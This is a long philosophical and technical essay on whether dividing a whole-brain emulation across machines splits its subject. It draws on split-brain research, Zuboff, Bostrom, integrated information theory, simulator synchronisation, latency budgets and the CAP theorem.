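
Bayne's reasons for counting a single subject don't carry over easily to emulations. He treats subjects as organisms, so a split-brain patient is one subject because she is one animal, but an emulation isn't an animal. Extending the switch model to emulations would require another reason to count one subject, such as a shared attention system that engineers could find in the software.

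Engineers could also look for the shared fright in an emulation, which nobody can do in a patient. They might find a single set of stored values that both halves read, as partial unity suggests, or a separate copy for each half. But software often keeps extra copies of a value on different machines to save time. If how many subjects there are depended on the number of copies, a programmer could change the number of subjects while speeding up the emulation.

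## Does splitting the hardware split the subject, or only splitting the computation?

Engineers can divide an emulation between machines without changing what it computes. Suppose one machine simulates a whole brain, and they move the right hemisphere to a second machine. If both machines wait for every message, each simulated neuron receives the same signals at the same simulated moments as before, and the emulation behaves the same way. This is a hardware cut. In a computational cut, the link between the machines loses or changes messages, so some neurons receive different signals and the emulation goes through different states.

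Callosotomy splits the brain's computation by stopping most of the messages between the hemispheres, but leaves the hemispheres side by side. No surgeon has ever done the reverse, moving the hemispheres apart while preserving every signal between them, so split-brain patients provide no direct evidence about an emulation that runs on several machines and loses no messages.

Engineers could check whether they had split only the hardware or the computation too. They would run the emulation from one saved state with the same random numbers, once on one machine and once on two, and compare every value. Tiny differences might appear even if no message went missing, because computers round off sums and the result can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser test, that errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, is a sensible standard for these differences.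 A link that carries only some of what the neurons exchange is a more serious problem. If the model includes gap junctions but the software sends only spikes between machines, moving neurons to a second machine also changes the computation.

If the emulation computes the same values whether or not the hardware is cut, it will give the same answers, so no behavioural test can show whether the cut affected the subject, and answering that question requires an argument or a theory.

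### Zuboff's divided brain

The philosopher Zuboff, in *The Story of a Brain*, imagines scientists who keep a friend's brain alive in a bath and give it pleasant experiences by making its neurons fire in the right patterns. One night a tipsy watchman stumbles against the bath and splits the brain into its two hemispheres. The scientists don't want to wait two months for it to heal, so they give up one normal condition of experience after another:

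1. *Proximity.* They start making wires to join each severed neuron to its old partner, so that the hemispheres needn't touch.
2. *Causal connection.* Somebody points out that signals would take slightly too long to travel along the wires, and radio has the same problem. They instead attach a device to each hemisphere that plays back the impulses the other one would have sent.
3. *Synchrony.* Since neither hemisphere now waits for the other, they run one half of an experience one day and the other half the next.

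Over the next ten centuries, people divide the brain further, until each neuron has its own bath and attendant. Then an attendant called Spoilar realises that, by the same reasoning, one neuron of each type firing once would be enough for every possible experience. The neurons in anybody's head already do that. His own experiences might then depend on nothing more than those firings, and he would have no reason to believe in the brains and neurons that led him to this conclusion.

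A scientist named Cassander objects along the way, and his colleagues always answer with some version of "How would the hemisphere know?" Only the first step is a hardware cut. The scientists didn't take it because signals between the hemispheres would have arrived late while the rest of the brain ran at its normal speed. In an emulation, every machine can wait for those signals, so engineers could separate the hemispheres without taking the second step.

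The absurd ending depends on the later steps, so it isn't evidence that distance matters. But anyone who accepts the colleagues' answer about distance seems committed to accepting the same answer about causation. Functionalists have a better reason for thinking distance unimportant, which is that moving the halves apart doesn't change which events cause which. If the left half had sent a different message, the right half would have responded differently, however long the cable. A recording would have played the same impulses whatever the left half did.

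It would also be hard to say how much distance between chips is too much. An emulation that needs several thousand chips already fills many racks, even if its operator thinks of it as one machine. If distance alone mattered, one subject would become two once the cables reached some length, even though nothing else had changed.

Distance could matter if consciousness were a property of a physical field. Cassander mutters about disrupting "some experiential field", and some scientists hold that consciousness depends on the brain's electromagnetic field. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) includes this view among fourteen challenges to conscious digital machines. Electromagnetic fields weaken with distance, so pulling two hemispheres apart might divide the field even if wires carried every signal. But Johnjoe McFadden, who defends a field theory,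 predicts that AI on conventional computers will never be conscious, and if he is right, an emulation on such computers has no subject to split.

### Theories about the flow of information

Computational functionalism implies that splitting the hardware alone does not split the subject, because the same computation produces the same subject. Splitting the computation could produce two subjects if it left two separate computations, each rich enough to produce a subject.

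The same reasoning applies when several emulations share a machine. A processor can run two programs by switching rapidly between them. Campero and colleagues describe Derek Shiller's question of whether, if both computations are conscious, their experiences would merge, blend or come in slices. If the two exchange no messages and neither affects what the other computes, functionalists can answer that there are two subjects, since sharing a chip doesn't join them, just as running one emulation on two chips doesn't divide it.

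But this applies only if a physical machine runs a computation, and functionalists disagree about what that takes. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, address the common objection that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet. They require the machine's internal states to really differ from one another in ways that affect what it does next, and a change in one part to affect the others as it would in the original system. It isn't enough that an observer can describe the machine as a brain.

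This suggests a test for a partitioned emulation. Engineers could make a simulated neuron in the left half fire and see whether the right half responded as it would in the brain. Two machines with a working link would pass, as would a single machine. A right half that received only recorded messages would fail, so this version of functionalism rules out the second step in Zuboff's story. Kanai and Ma conclude only that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, a simulation that has it is conscious. They don't claim that present digital systems have it.

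According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, such as those for speech, memory and planning. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2022), in *The “Slicing Problem” for Computational Theories of Consciousness*, explain that theories of this type usually define consciousness by functions that different physical systems could perform. So splitting the hardware should make no difference on this theory either.

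After a computational cut, the number of subjects would depend on where the cut was made. If each side kept a workspace and enough processes to use it, there would probably be two. If one machine held the whole workspace and the other held only the early stages of vision, cutting the link between them would probably leave one subject who couldn't see. A cut through the workspace is harder to judge, since it might leave two smaller workspaces or none that worked.

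Eric Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* counts a biological theory among the three major accounts of what makes a state conscious. If consciousness requires living tissue, an emulation has no subject for either kind of cut to divide. Other theorists accept that a computer could in principle be conscious but require the parts of an experience to occur together in physical time, so slow links between machines could matter even if every message arrived at the right simulated moment.

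### Integrated information theory and the chips

According to integrated information theory, the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's account of consciousness, consciousness depends on a system's physical parts, not on the program it runs. To calculate Φ, the theory's measure of integration, theorists imagine dividing the system at its weakest point and work out how much this changes the ways its parts can affect one another. If the division changes nothing, Φ is zero and the system is just a collection of parts.

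Under the theory's exclusion rule, when several systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, justify the rule by arguing that the same mechanism would otherwise count twice.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Φ is 10 for a whole cortex and 6 for each hemisphere on its own. Only the whole is conscious. As a surgeon thins the callosum, the whole's Φ falls to 9, 8 and 7, and there is still one mind. When it falls just below 6, each hemisphere has a higher Φ than the whole, and two minds replace one. Koch's prediction of a sudden split in patients like BT also rests on this reasoning. Tononi and Koch add that we know split-brain patients have two minds, but according to the joint review of 2020, the evidence could not show this.

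The theory has very different implications for emulations. Tononi and Koch hold that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain would experience "next to nothing". *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes their expectation that such a computer would probably break down into many small systems with low Φ. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), this would happen whatever software the computer ran.

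*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) compares three devices, each made of three on-off units. All three produce an output after eight input pulses and go through equivalent sequences of internal states, but their units are connected differently. The first two are each a single system, though with different causal structures, and the third splits into two smaller systems with low Φ. By the theory's standard, identical behaviour can come from one whole or from two separate pieces.

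David Chalmers has asked why integrated information theory should rule out consciousness in ordinary computers, since the theory considers a system at every level of description and an emulation can be described at the level of its simulated neurons. Campero and colleagues report the usual reply that simulated neurons affect one another only through the underlying hardware, such as a processor that executes instructions in sequence, so Φ stays low at every level.

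Kanai and Ma cite a 2024 argument by Findlay and colleagues that a computer can simulate a small system perfectly without sharing its experience. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) restates the result and argues that we should judge theories by how well they explain human consciousness, since more sophisticated AI won't settle which is right. The same applies to emulations, because a faithful emulation would claim to be conscious whichever theory was right.

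The weak point is the step from small systems to large ones. Tononi and Koch accept that nobody can calculate Φ precisely for a realistic system, so the claim about a cluster of several thousand chips is an extrapolation. But if the claim is correct, a hardware cut can't split an emulated subject on conventional machines, because no subject ever included the whole emulation.

Splitting the hardware might matter a great deal if the hardware is unconventional. *What we are is more than what we do* allows that a silicon brain could be conscious if its causal structure were very similar to a natural brain's. Suppose builders made one with a physical unit for every neuron and a wire for every connection, then put the hemispheres on separate boards and replaced the 200 million wires between them with one fast cable that carried the messages in turn. Every message might still arrive on time, but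 the boards would now influence each other only through one narrow device, and Φ for the pair could fall below Φ for each board. There would then be two subjects according to integrated information theory but one according to functionalism, with no difference in behaviour.

According to integrated information theory, even a silent connection can contribute to an experience. Tononi and Koch argue that neurons that aren't firing contribute as long as they could fire, and would stop contributing if a drug disabled them. By the same reasoning, unplugging a cable between the two boards while it was carrying nothing could change the experience at once.

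### One computer that becomes two

All the cuts so far put different neurons on each side. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers dividing a computer so that each side is a complete copy. A callosotomy is like tearing a two-ply tissue across to get two half-size pieces, while Bostrom's division is like peeling the layers apart to get two full-size ones.

He assumes that a computer built from copper wires is running a conscious program, and changes each wire in steps:

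1. Current flows along the wire.
2. Bostrom imagines a flat plane running lengthwise through the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. He inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. He pulls the two halves of the wire far apart.

Once the memory and logic circuits are split in the same way, there are two computers running the same program. Bostrom thinks there are now two experiences that feel exactly alike, and that the second appeared at step 3. Before that step, if something had blocked the top half of the wire, the current would have gone around it through the bottom half. Afterwards it couldn't, so the two halves could behave differently, although in fact they still do the same things.

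His main argument for counting two experiences is ethical. If copying a brain in severe pain added no pain, the pain would be no reason not to make the copy. If the universe is infinite, as he thinks likely, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so on this view nobody could ever cause new pain. He also finds it odd that whether your brain produces an experience should depend on whether a brain in a distant galaxy has already been in the same state. These arguments show how much one would have to give up to count only one experience, as Zuboff was willing to do in later work.

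The copies can also separate gradually. If engineers insulated one component after another, they would duplicate more and more of the experience. If they instead used leaky insulation everywhere and slowly made it thicker, Bostrom thinks the number of experiences could be a fraction between one and two. A pain would feel the same throughout, but there would be more of it. He argues that because the hardware changes smoothly, a jump in the number of experiences would be arbitrary. Integrated information theory is a counterexample to this as a general rule, because in that theory the number of minds jumps while Φ changes smoothly.

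Gómez-Emilsson and Percy use this to challenge any theory on which the physical material doesn't matter. They describe a computer made of water pipes, in which a stream stands for 1 and no stream for 0. When two streams collide, the water falls into a cup and flows out, which makes a gate that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet into every pipe and gate, dividing the water lengthwise. Food colouring added to one side stays there, and each side carries out the whole computation. Pressing the button again merges the two sides.

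If each running copy is conscious, splitting the hardware doubles the number of conscious minds without adding any matter. Starting from one mind, ten rounds of splitting would produce 1,024. If identical computations share one experience, splitting adds no minds, but a tiny change to one copy might then create a whole new mind at once, a fraction of one, or nothing until the difference passed some threshold. This view would also have strange moral consequences. If three people were suffering in slightly different ways, one could reduce the number of sufferers by making their states identical, even if this meant hurting one of them more.

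The lack of extra matter is less troubling than it sounds, because anyone who thinks callosotomy turns one subject into two already accepts that a cut can add a subject without adding tissue. Each half of the water computer keeps all the abilities of the whole only because the pipes had room for two streams from the start.

Campero and colleagues raise the harder question of whether the sheet is needed at all. The water on each side of the dividing line was already flowing in the right pattern before the sheet went in, so perhaps there were two minds all along. Bostrom can reply that the two sides couldn't yet have behaved differently from each other. But this reply makes the number of experiences depend on something that never happens, and some philosophers think consciousness should depend only on what a system actually does.

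### Copies made in case a machine fails

Operators of important computer systems often run the same program on several machines, so that the work continues if one breaks. An emulation would need some such protection. If it ran on 9,000 chips and each failed once in five years on average, a chip would fail about every five hours.

The common methods have different implications if Bostrom is right:

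| Method | What runs | How many experiences |
|---|---|---|
| Saved states | One emulation, which the software regularly saves to disk | One, but restarting may repeat some of it |
| Independent copies | Two or more complete emulations with the same inputs and random numbers | One for each copy |
| Voting | Three copies of each small calculation, with the majority result going to all three | One |
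| Copying some of the machines | One emulation, with a second copy of certain parts | One, and perhaps a duplicate of part of it |

Machines that vote produce only one experience because the copies keep rejoining. Bostrom argues that duplicating each logic gate and then merging the results adds no experience, since a single gate does too little to support one. A second experience begins when a separate stretch of computation is large enough, and lasts long enough, to have been conscious by itself. The number of experiences therefore depends on how often the machines vote. If they voted every simulated millisecond, no copy would run separately for long, while Tononi and Koch suggest that one moment of experience takes something like a hundred milliseconds. Copies that voted only once a simulated hour would each have had their own hour of experience.

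Software that only compares the copies and raises an alarm when they differ doesn't join them in this way. The copies could still diverge, and if they lost contact and received different inputs, they would soon have different experiences.

Bostrom counts experiences, not subjects, and leaves open whether one person could have two identical experiences at once. On Bayne's principle, one subject can't, so an independent backup would be a separate subject. It would suffer whatever the original suffered, and switching it off would end that subject even though the emulation carried on talking as before.

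An operator who isn't sure whether identical copies count separately could avoid independent copies and rely on saved states, but this doesn't remove the problem entirely. Suppose a machine fails ten simulated minutes after the last save. The operator restarts the emulation from that save, and with the same inputs and random numbers it goes through the same ten minutes again. If those minutes were painful and Bostrom is right, the pain happens twice, although the emulation remembers it only once. Saving the state every simulated second would limit the repetition to a second.

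## How much delay between its parts can an emulation tolerate?

Splitting an emulation across machines leaves its computation unchanged only if every message takes effect at the right simulated moment. Messages between machines take time, but so do signals between the hemispheres of a living brain, and people function well with those delays.

### How long signals take to cross a living brain

In 1912 the psychologist Albert Poffenberger measured how long a signal takes to cross between the hemispheres. In his method, a light flashes to one side of a fixed point, and the person presses a button as quickly as possible. If the light flashes on the left and the person uses the left hand, the right hemisphere both sees the light and moves the hand. If the person uses the right hand, a signal normally has to cross to the left hemisphere first. The average extra time is called the crossed–uncrossed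 difference. It is much smaller than the ordinary variation between presses, so researchers average over hundreds of trials.

In people with an intact callosum, the difference is usually 3 or 4 milliseconds. It is about 15 to 20 in people born without one and roughly 30 to 60 in split-brain patients, so losing the callosum slows this response without abolishing it. But pressing a button requires only a very simple signal to cross, so these figures are a poor guide to how quickly detailed information crosses.

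Fibre width gives another estimate of the delay. As a rule of thumb, a fibre with myelin carries signals at about 6 metres per second for each micrometre of its diameter. Over a path of 10 centimetres, a fibre 4 micrometres wide would take about 4 milliseconds, close to the difference in intact people, and a fibre 0.4 micrometres wide would take about 40 milliseconds. Spikes that leave one hemisphere together reach the other spread over tens of milliseconds, so there is no single callosal delay.

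Larger brains have longer delays, but not in proportion to their size. *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* (Bennett 2026), a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, reanalysed published estimates of crossing time for 15 primates from 14 species. The heaviest brain was 148 times the mass of the lightest, but the crossing time was only about three times as long. The crossing time for a fibre of median width was over 25 milliseconds in four of the 15 animals.

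In 1994 John Ringo and colleagues conjectured that the hemispheres specialise because messages between them are delayed. If a message takes 25 milliseconds each way, the hemispheres can complete at most 20 round trips a second. A task that needs many quick exchanges, as producing speech may, would then work better within one hemisphere. The conjecture is plausible, but specialisation could have other causes.

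Even in an intact brain, the hemispheres work partly independently. Brincat and Miller, in *Cognitive independence and interactions between cerebral hemispheres*, review experiments in which people remembered more items when these were divided between the two halves of the visual field. In monkeys attending to one side of a screen, the tuning of each hemisphere's visual cortex to the task varied from trial to trial independently of the other's. In another task, prefrontal neurons at first responded mainly to objects on the opposite side, and it took a few hundred milliseconds for both hemispheres to represent whether the target was present. These tasks didn't require the monkeys to combine the two sides, so they probably understate how closely the hemispheres can work together. Still, a few hundred milliseconds is much longer than a signal takes to cross the callosum along any fibre.

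### How simulators keep their machines in step

Most programs that simulate large networks of spiking neurons advance in fixed steps of simulated time. They can let their machines work separately for short periods because no simulated signal arrives instantly. Suppose the shortest connection between two machines has a delay of 1 millisecond:

1. Both machines have finished simulating everything up to the 100th millisecond.
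2. A spike that leaves one machine during the next millisecond can't affect a neuron on the other until after the 101st.
3. Each machine therefore simulates that millisecond without hearing from the other.
4. They exchange all the spikes from that period, wait until every message has arrived, and continue.

One exchange per shortest delay is enough for the machines to process every cause before its effects. If the link slows down, the machines wait longer at step 4, and the run takes more wall-clock time. If a message took an hour, the emulation would pause for an hour and then continue from where it stopped. Any emulated subject would have no sign of the pause unless it was in contact with the outside world.

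Lober, Diesmann and Kunkel (2026), in *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale simulations of spiking neural networks*, identify communication between machines as the bottleneck in large simulations. Programmers have found ways to overlap some of this communication with computation. One simulator exchanges spikes twice in each interval the length of the shortest delay, so that messages from one half of the interval can travel while the machines compute the next.

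Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, go further and let the machines run ahead without waiting. If a spike arrives late, the software returns the affected neuron to its state just before the spike should have had its effect, then recalculates its activity up to the present. If the neuron had fired when it shouldn't have, the software sends an "anti-spike" to cancel the mistaken spike on other machines, which may have to recalculate too. The machines still synchronise at regular intervals, which limits how far back a correction can reach. On a model of a marmoset brain, this method ran up to 1.4 times as fast as the simulator it was built on.

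In an emulation, this method would briefly run activity that the software later replaced. If the emulation were conscious, one might worry that the discarded activity was an extra experience that nobody remembered. But recalculating a few neurons over a short period probably wouldn't create a second experience by Bostrom's test for when one begins.

### When the machines don't wait

An operator who needs the emulation to keep pace with the outside world might let it run freely and never correct late spikes. If the emulation runs in real time and a spike arrives 30 milliseconds late, it takes 40 milliseconds to cross a callosal connection instead of 10.

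Many neurons respond strongly only when several inputs arrive within a few milliseconds of each other. A neuron that receives input from both hemispheres might therefore fail to fire if one hemisphere's spikes arrived late, even if every spike eventually reached it. An irregular delay would do more damage than a constant one, because spikes sent together would no longer arrive together.

Late spikes could also change what the emulation learns. At many synapses, a connection grows stronger if its input arrives just before the receiving neuron fires and weaker if it arrives just after. If the emulation includes this rule, a slow link might gradually weaken the connections that use it, and repairing the link wouldn't immediately restore them. The brain can also compensate for some delay. According to Brincat and Miller, when people track an object across the midline, the receiving hemisphere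 seems to anticipate its arrival. An emulation might compensate for modest delays in the same way, at least for predictable events.

### How fast the largest simulations run

*Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) describes a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses across 86 regions. One second of activity took no more than 32 seconds to compute on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer.

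The largest simulation, described in *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), had 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain, and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 18,432 nodes of China's LineShine supercomputer. The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper doesn't give the amount of simulated time this covered, so readers can't work out from it how far the model was from real time.

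The CerebroSim simulation ran as almost 295,000 processes, each of which sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average. The average message was only 357 bytes, but the links work efficiently with packets of several thousand bytes, so CerebroSim bundles messages going the same way. It sends the most urgent spikes first and uses spare capacity to send others early, but each spike still takes effect at its proper simulated step. The average connection allowed about 76 steps for delivery, and the shortest allowed one.

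CerebroSim is still far from an emulation. Its builders used brain scans to estimate how many neurons each small region has and how strongly regions connect, but they generated the individual connections at random. To save memory, the program can recreate these connections when it needs them instead of storing them. An emulation would have to store its connections, because they would have to match those of a particular person. In a test on part of the model, recreating the connections needed about a third of the memory that storing them did. An emulation might therefore need several times as many machines as CerebroSim, and more machines usually means more communication.

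### A latency budget

The longest delay a link can have without slowing an emulation down depends on two numbers. Let *d* be the shortest simulated delay of any connection across the cut, and let *s* be the speed-up, the number of simulated seconds that pass in each wall-clock second. A spike sent now has to take effect *d* later in simulated time, and the receiving machine reaches that moment after *d/s* of wall-clock time. So

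link latency ≤ d / s.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the tolerable delay also limits how far apart the parts can be. The table compares a 10-millisecond callosal connection with a 0.1-millisecond local one.

| Speed of the emulation | Cut through the callosum (10 ms) | Cut through local wiring (0.1 ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 of real time, like the mouse cortex | 320 ms, or 64,000 km of fibre | 3.2 ms, or 640 km |
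| Real time | 10 ms, or 2,000 km | 0.1 ms, or 20 km |
| 100 times real time | 0.1 ms, or 20 km | 0.001 ms, or 200 m |

The emulation's two hemispheres could be on opposite sides of the world if it ran at the speed of the mouse simulation, or in different countries if it ran in real time.

These distances are upper limits, because switches add delay, cables don't run in straight lines, and the machines need some of the time to compute. The shortest delay sets the limit for the whole cut, so if the thickest callosal fibres take 4 milliseconds, the limit for an emulation running in real time falls to 800 kilometres. The capacity the link needs also rises in proportion to the speed-up.

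If the delay exceeds the budget and the machines wait for each other's messages, the emulation only slows down. A message takes at least 28 milliseconds to travel the roughly 5,600 kilometres between London and New York. An emulation with one hemisphere in each city would need at least 28 milliseconds to simulate each 10 milliseconds of brain activity, so it would run at no more than about a third of real time.

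In this comparison, a cut through local wiring allows 100 times less delay. *Exploiting network topology in brain-scale multi-area model simulations* (Lober, 2024) describes a model of the macaque visual cortex in which signals between areas take milliseconds, while signals within one area can take as little as 0.1 milliseconds. At 100 times real time, a local cut would leave a thousandth of a millisecond for each message. A single hop on LineShine's network takes slightly longer than that, before any computing. A cut through gap junctions would allow even less delay, since they transmit almost instantly.

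Engineers therefore have a reason to keep each cortical area on one machine, or on a few that are close together, and to place the longer links between areas. The midline is a particularly good place for a slow link because nearly all the connections across it are long. An operator who divided an emulation between two buildings might well divide it at the midline, as surgeons do in split-brain operations.

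### Bennett's limit on the size of a mind

So far, a slow link has been harmless as long as the machines wait. Bennett's preprint offers a reason to doubt this. It starts from the idea that a conscious moment takes up a window of time, θ, often put at tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The moment has "ingredients", physical facts such as particular neurons firing. Bennett distinguishes two requirements:

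- *Chord.* At some instant within the window, all the ingredients are present together, and the places that hold them also exchange signals in both directions before the window closes.
- *Arpeggio.* Each ingredient occurs at some point in the window, but they needn't ever coincide.

The names come from music, where the notes of a chord sound together and those of an arpeggio one after another. Bennett calls Arpeggio strictly weaker than Chord, because ingredients that occur together have all occurred. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) restates the theory but treats Chord and Arpeggio as different regimes, neither weaker than the other, so readers need to check which definitions a paper uses.

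The size limit applies only to Chord. If two places must complete a round trip within θ, and signals travel no faster than *v*, they can be at most vθ/2 apart. If the two most distant places are joined by a chain of *h* such links, the diameter *D* of the whole system must satisfy

D ≤ κvθ, where κ = h/2.

If every place communicates through a central hub, the longest chain has two links and κ is 1. If every place has to communicate directly with every other, κ is one half.

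Bennett's worked example uses a window of 20 milliseconds and a signal speed of 10 metres per second. The largest possible mind would then be 20 centimetres across with a hub and 10 centimetres without one. A human brain is about 15 centimetres across, so by these numbers it could have a single mind only if it had something like a hub. With the 50-millisecond window Bennett uses elsewhere, the brain could have a single mind with or without a hub. The result depends heavily on the length of the window, which nobody has measured precisely.

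The maximum length also depends on which parts must communicate directly. With the same window and speed, a chain of 100 links would allow a mind 10 metres long. Without independent evidence about the links, the formula can't give a definite maximum.

The primate data provide a lower limit for θ. If the median fibre takes more than 25 milliseconds each way, as it did in four of the 15 animals, a round trip takes more than 50. A moment that relied on such fibres wouldn't fit into Bennett's 50-millisecond window, although one that relied on faster fibres might. Bennett also built a simple model of places exchanging signals with random delays, in which integration collapsed close to the predicted size. But the model assumed that a moment is integrated only if all the exchanges finish in time, so the collapse illustrates that assumption and isn't evidence that it holds for consciousness.

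Bennett's evidence for Chord itself is indirect. Distant brain areas briefly synchronise when people consciously perceive a stimulus, and in deep sleep a magnetic pulse to the cortex produces a strong local response that doesn't spread. Both findings suggest that consciousness goes with coordination across the brain, but Bennett accepts that they don't prove that everything in an experience has to be present at one instant.

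### Is the window in simulated or wall-clock time?

For an emulation, the tolerable delay depends on which clock measures θ. Suppose signals take 10 simulated milliseconds to cross the callosum in each direction, and the window is 50 milliseconds. A round trip takes 20 simulated milliseconds, well within the window.

If the window θ is measured in simulated time, the round trip fits within it at any emulation speed. At a tenth of real time, the round trip takes 200 milliseconds of wall-clock time and the window lasts 500.

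If θ is always 50 milliseconds of wall-clock time, the round trip no longer fits within it once the emulation runs slower than 0.4 times real time. An operator could then divide a mind by slowing the emulation from 0.41 to 0.39 times real time, although every simulated neuron would do exactly the same things in the same order. The result is just as odd at 100 times real time, when the window would cover five simulated seconds, long enough for a whole sentence to belong to a single moment.

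Bennett defines the window, θ, in objective physical time, but also argues that its length can't be chosen freely. Processes such as feedback loops between neurons set it, and where a moment depends on its ingredients overlapping in time, the window can't be longer than those ingredients last. In a slowed emulation, the loops take longer and the ingredients last longer in exact proportion, so by Bennett's own reasoning θ should lengthen by the same factor. Someone could hold that consciousness needs a fixed amount of physical time, but they would have to explain why, when nothing inside the emulation depends on that amount.

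Chord also requires the ingredients to coincide, which is harder for computers. Bennett argues that a cluster of chips could easily exchange signals within the window but might still fail this requirement, because its processors update only a fraction of the values at any instant. If a moment has a million ingredients and the machine can activate only a thousand at once, they never all coincide.

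This argument assumes that a value counts only while a processor is changing it. A simulated neuron's voltage stays in memory after the update, so by the time the machines synchronise, every neuron's value for that simulated moment is stored somewhere. Bennett allows that ingredients that persist can come to overlap. If stored values count as ingredients, an emulation that waits for all its messages could satisfy this requirement every time it synchronised. A freely running emulation might not, because its machines could hold values from different simulated moments. If stored values don't count, the hardware is the problem, and shortening the delay between machines wouldn't help.

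### Does delay alone split a mind?

In Scientific American's *Too Hard for Science?*, the science fiction author and former marine biologist Peter Watts gives a simpler, popular version of the idea. He says that consciousness "is a function of latency" and suggests that "I" becomes "we" if signals take too long to cross the brain. As evidence, he says that split-brain surgery makes the hemispheres communicate by a longer route, through the lower brain, and produces two conscious entities.

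Split-brain evidence doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because a callosotomy also cuts around 200 million fibres. The crossed–uncrossed difference suggests that a simple signal still gets across, or reaches the hand some other way, less than a tenth of a second late. Patients have seconds to answer in a bedside test, yet some, such as TJ, still couldn't match a touch on one hand to the corresponding place on the other. Delay can't explain why the information never seems to arrive. Researchers also still disagree about whether the surgery leaves two conscious subjects.

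Other cases also suggest that latency isn't the whole explanation. People born without a callosum take several times as long as usual to pass a simple signal between the hemispheres, yet most show no disconnection syndrome. Multiple sclerosis can slow signals in the callosum by stripping myelin from its fibres, but it isn't known for producing a second mind.

A short delay isn't enough for unity either. Watts mentions the Hogan twins, who are joined at the thalamus and can tap into each other's senses but appear to have distinct personalities. Signals between them presumably have no farther to travel than signals between one person's hemispheres. If the twins are two subjects, that is probably because of which brain areas are connected and how richly.

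Delay could still matter by changing the computation. In a freely running emulation, a long enough delay might leave each half acting on old information from the other, and in the extreme the halves might behave like two people exchanging letters. Engineers could look for the delay at which abilities start to fail by starting an emulation repeatedly from one saved state and delivering every message across the midline 10, 50, 200 or 1,000 simulated milliseconds late. No spikes would be lost, so any failure would come from the delay. Even a short delay would probably stop the emulation from seeing two dots on opposite sides as one moving dot, because that depends on precise timing. It should be able to compare two shapes at much longer delays, as long as each half could remember its own shape until the other's arrived. If it could still compare shapes after a delay of a whole second, that would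 be good evidence that access unity doesn't need fast links, but phenomenal unity might be more sensitive to delay.

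## What happens to the subject when parts of an emulation lose contact and reconnect?

If the two halves of an emulation lose contact, the software can stop both until the link returns, or keep them running and reconcile the differences later. Stopping them delays the emulation. Keeping them running may turn one subject into two, and reconnecting the halves may then affect both subjects.

Suppose Ruth is an emulated woman who runs in real time, and that emulations like her can be conscious. One machine simulates her left hemisphere and another her right. Each machine also has a copy of her brainstem, her body and the virtual flat she lives in, and the software keeps the copies identical. A signal takes 10 milliseconds to cross between her hemispheres. The link between the machines fails and comes back after either 50 milliseconds, ten seconds or a day.

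### Stop or carry on

Engineers who run websites and databases face the same choice. The computer scientist Eric Brewer described it in 2000, and it became known as the CAP theorem. Gilbert and Lynch (2012), in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*, define the three properties behind the initials:

- *Consistency:* every answer is correct, as if a single server had handled all the requests in order.
- *Availability:* every request eventually gets an answer.
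- *Partition tolerance:* the service has to cope with a network that delays or loses messages.

Under the theorem, no service that stores shared data can guarantee both consistency and availability if the network can lose messages. To prove this, suppose one server is cut off from the rest and someone has stored either 1 or 2 on it. Someone else then asks another server for the value. No message gets through, so the second server has the same information in both cases, however long it waits. It must either risk a wrong answer or never answer.

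The theorem is about stored data, but the same reasoning applies to Ruth. A neuron in her right hemisphere receives a fibre from a neuron in her left. To update it, the right machine needs data on whether the left neuron fired 10 milliseconds ago, which it can't get while the link is down. If the machine waits for the link to return, Ruth's brain activity will be the same as if she ran on a single computer. If it treats the left neuron as silent, she carries on, but her computation has changed.

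The software can't determine at the start how long a failure will last. It can't even determine whether the link has failed, because a slow message looks the same as a lost one. Engineers therefore have to choose a policy before they know whether the interruption will last 50 milliseconds or a day.

*A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) reports that database engineers already knew about this trade-off in the 1970s, and explains that a system that has to look like a single copy may need to delay its work until the link returns. According to Wikipedia's *CAP theorem*, Brewer later said that designers have to give up consistency or availability only during a partition, and that better recovery techniques let them have a lot of both. Gilbert and Lynch add that large systems often make different choices for different parts. Ruth's operator could likewise stop both hemispheres but have other software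 tell her callers that she is unavailable.

### Fifty milliseconds, ten seconds and a day

The table uses the earlier rough figures of 200 million callosal fibres and one spike a second in each.

| Length of failure | If both halves stop | If both halves run on |
|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | Ruth pauses for less than a blink | About 10 million spikes don't cross in time |
| Ten seconds | A caller hears a silence | About 2 billion spikes don't cross, and each half has thoughts of its own |
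| A day | Ruth resumes a day behind the world | About 17 trillion spikes don't cross, and each half forms lasting memories of a different day |

If both halves stop when they lose contact, Ruth later resumes from the state she was in. She has no new memories to reconcile, and there are as many subjects as before, unless a pause can end a subject.

If both halves keep running for 50 milliseconds after the link fails, the software can discard the missing spikes, deliver them late, or return both halves to the moment of failure and recalculate. Ruth might misjudge a ball crossing the middle of her view, but her two halves would form hardly any separate memories. Nearly every account would still count one subject. Some signals take about 40 milliseconds to cross a healthy callosum, and if a moment of experience lasts about 100 milliseconds, neither half has time for a separate one. Integrated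 information theory is an exception, at least for hardware built like a brain, because losing the connection would change Φ at once.

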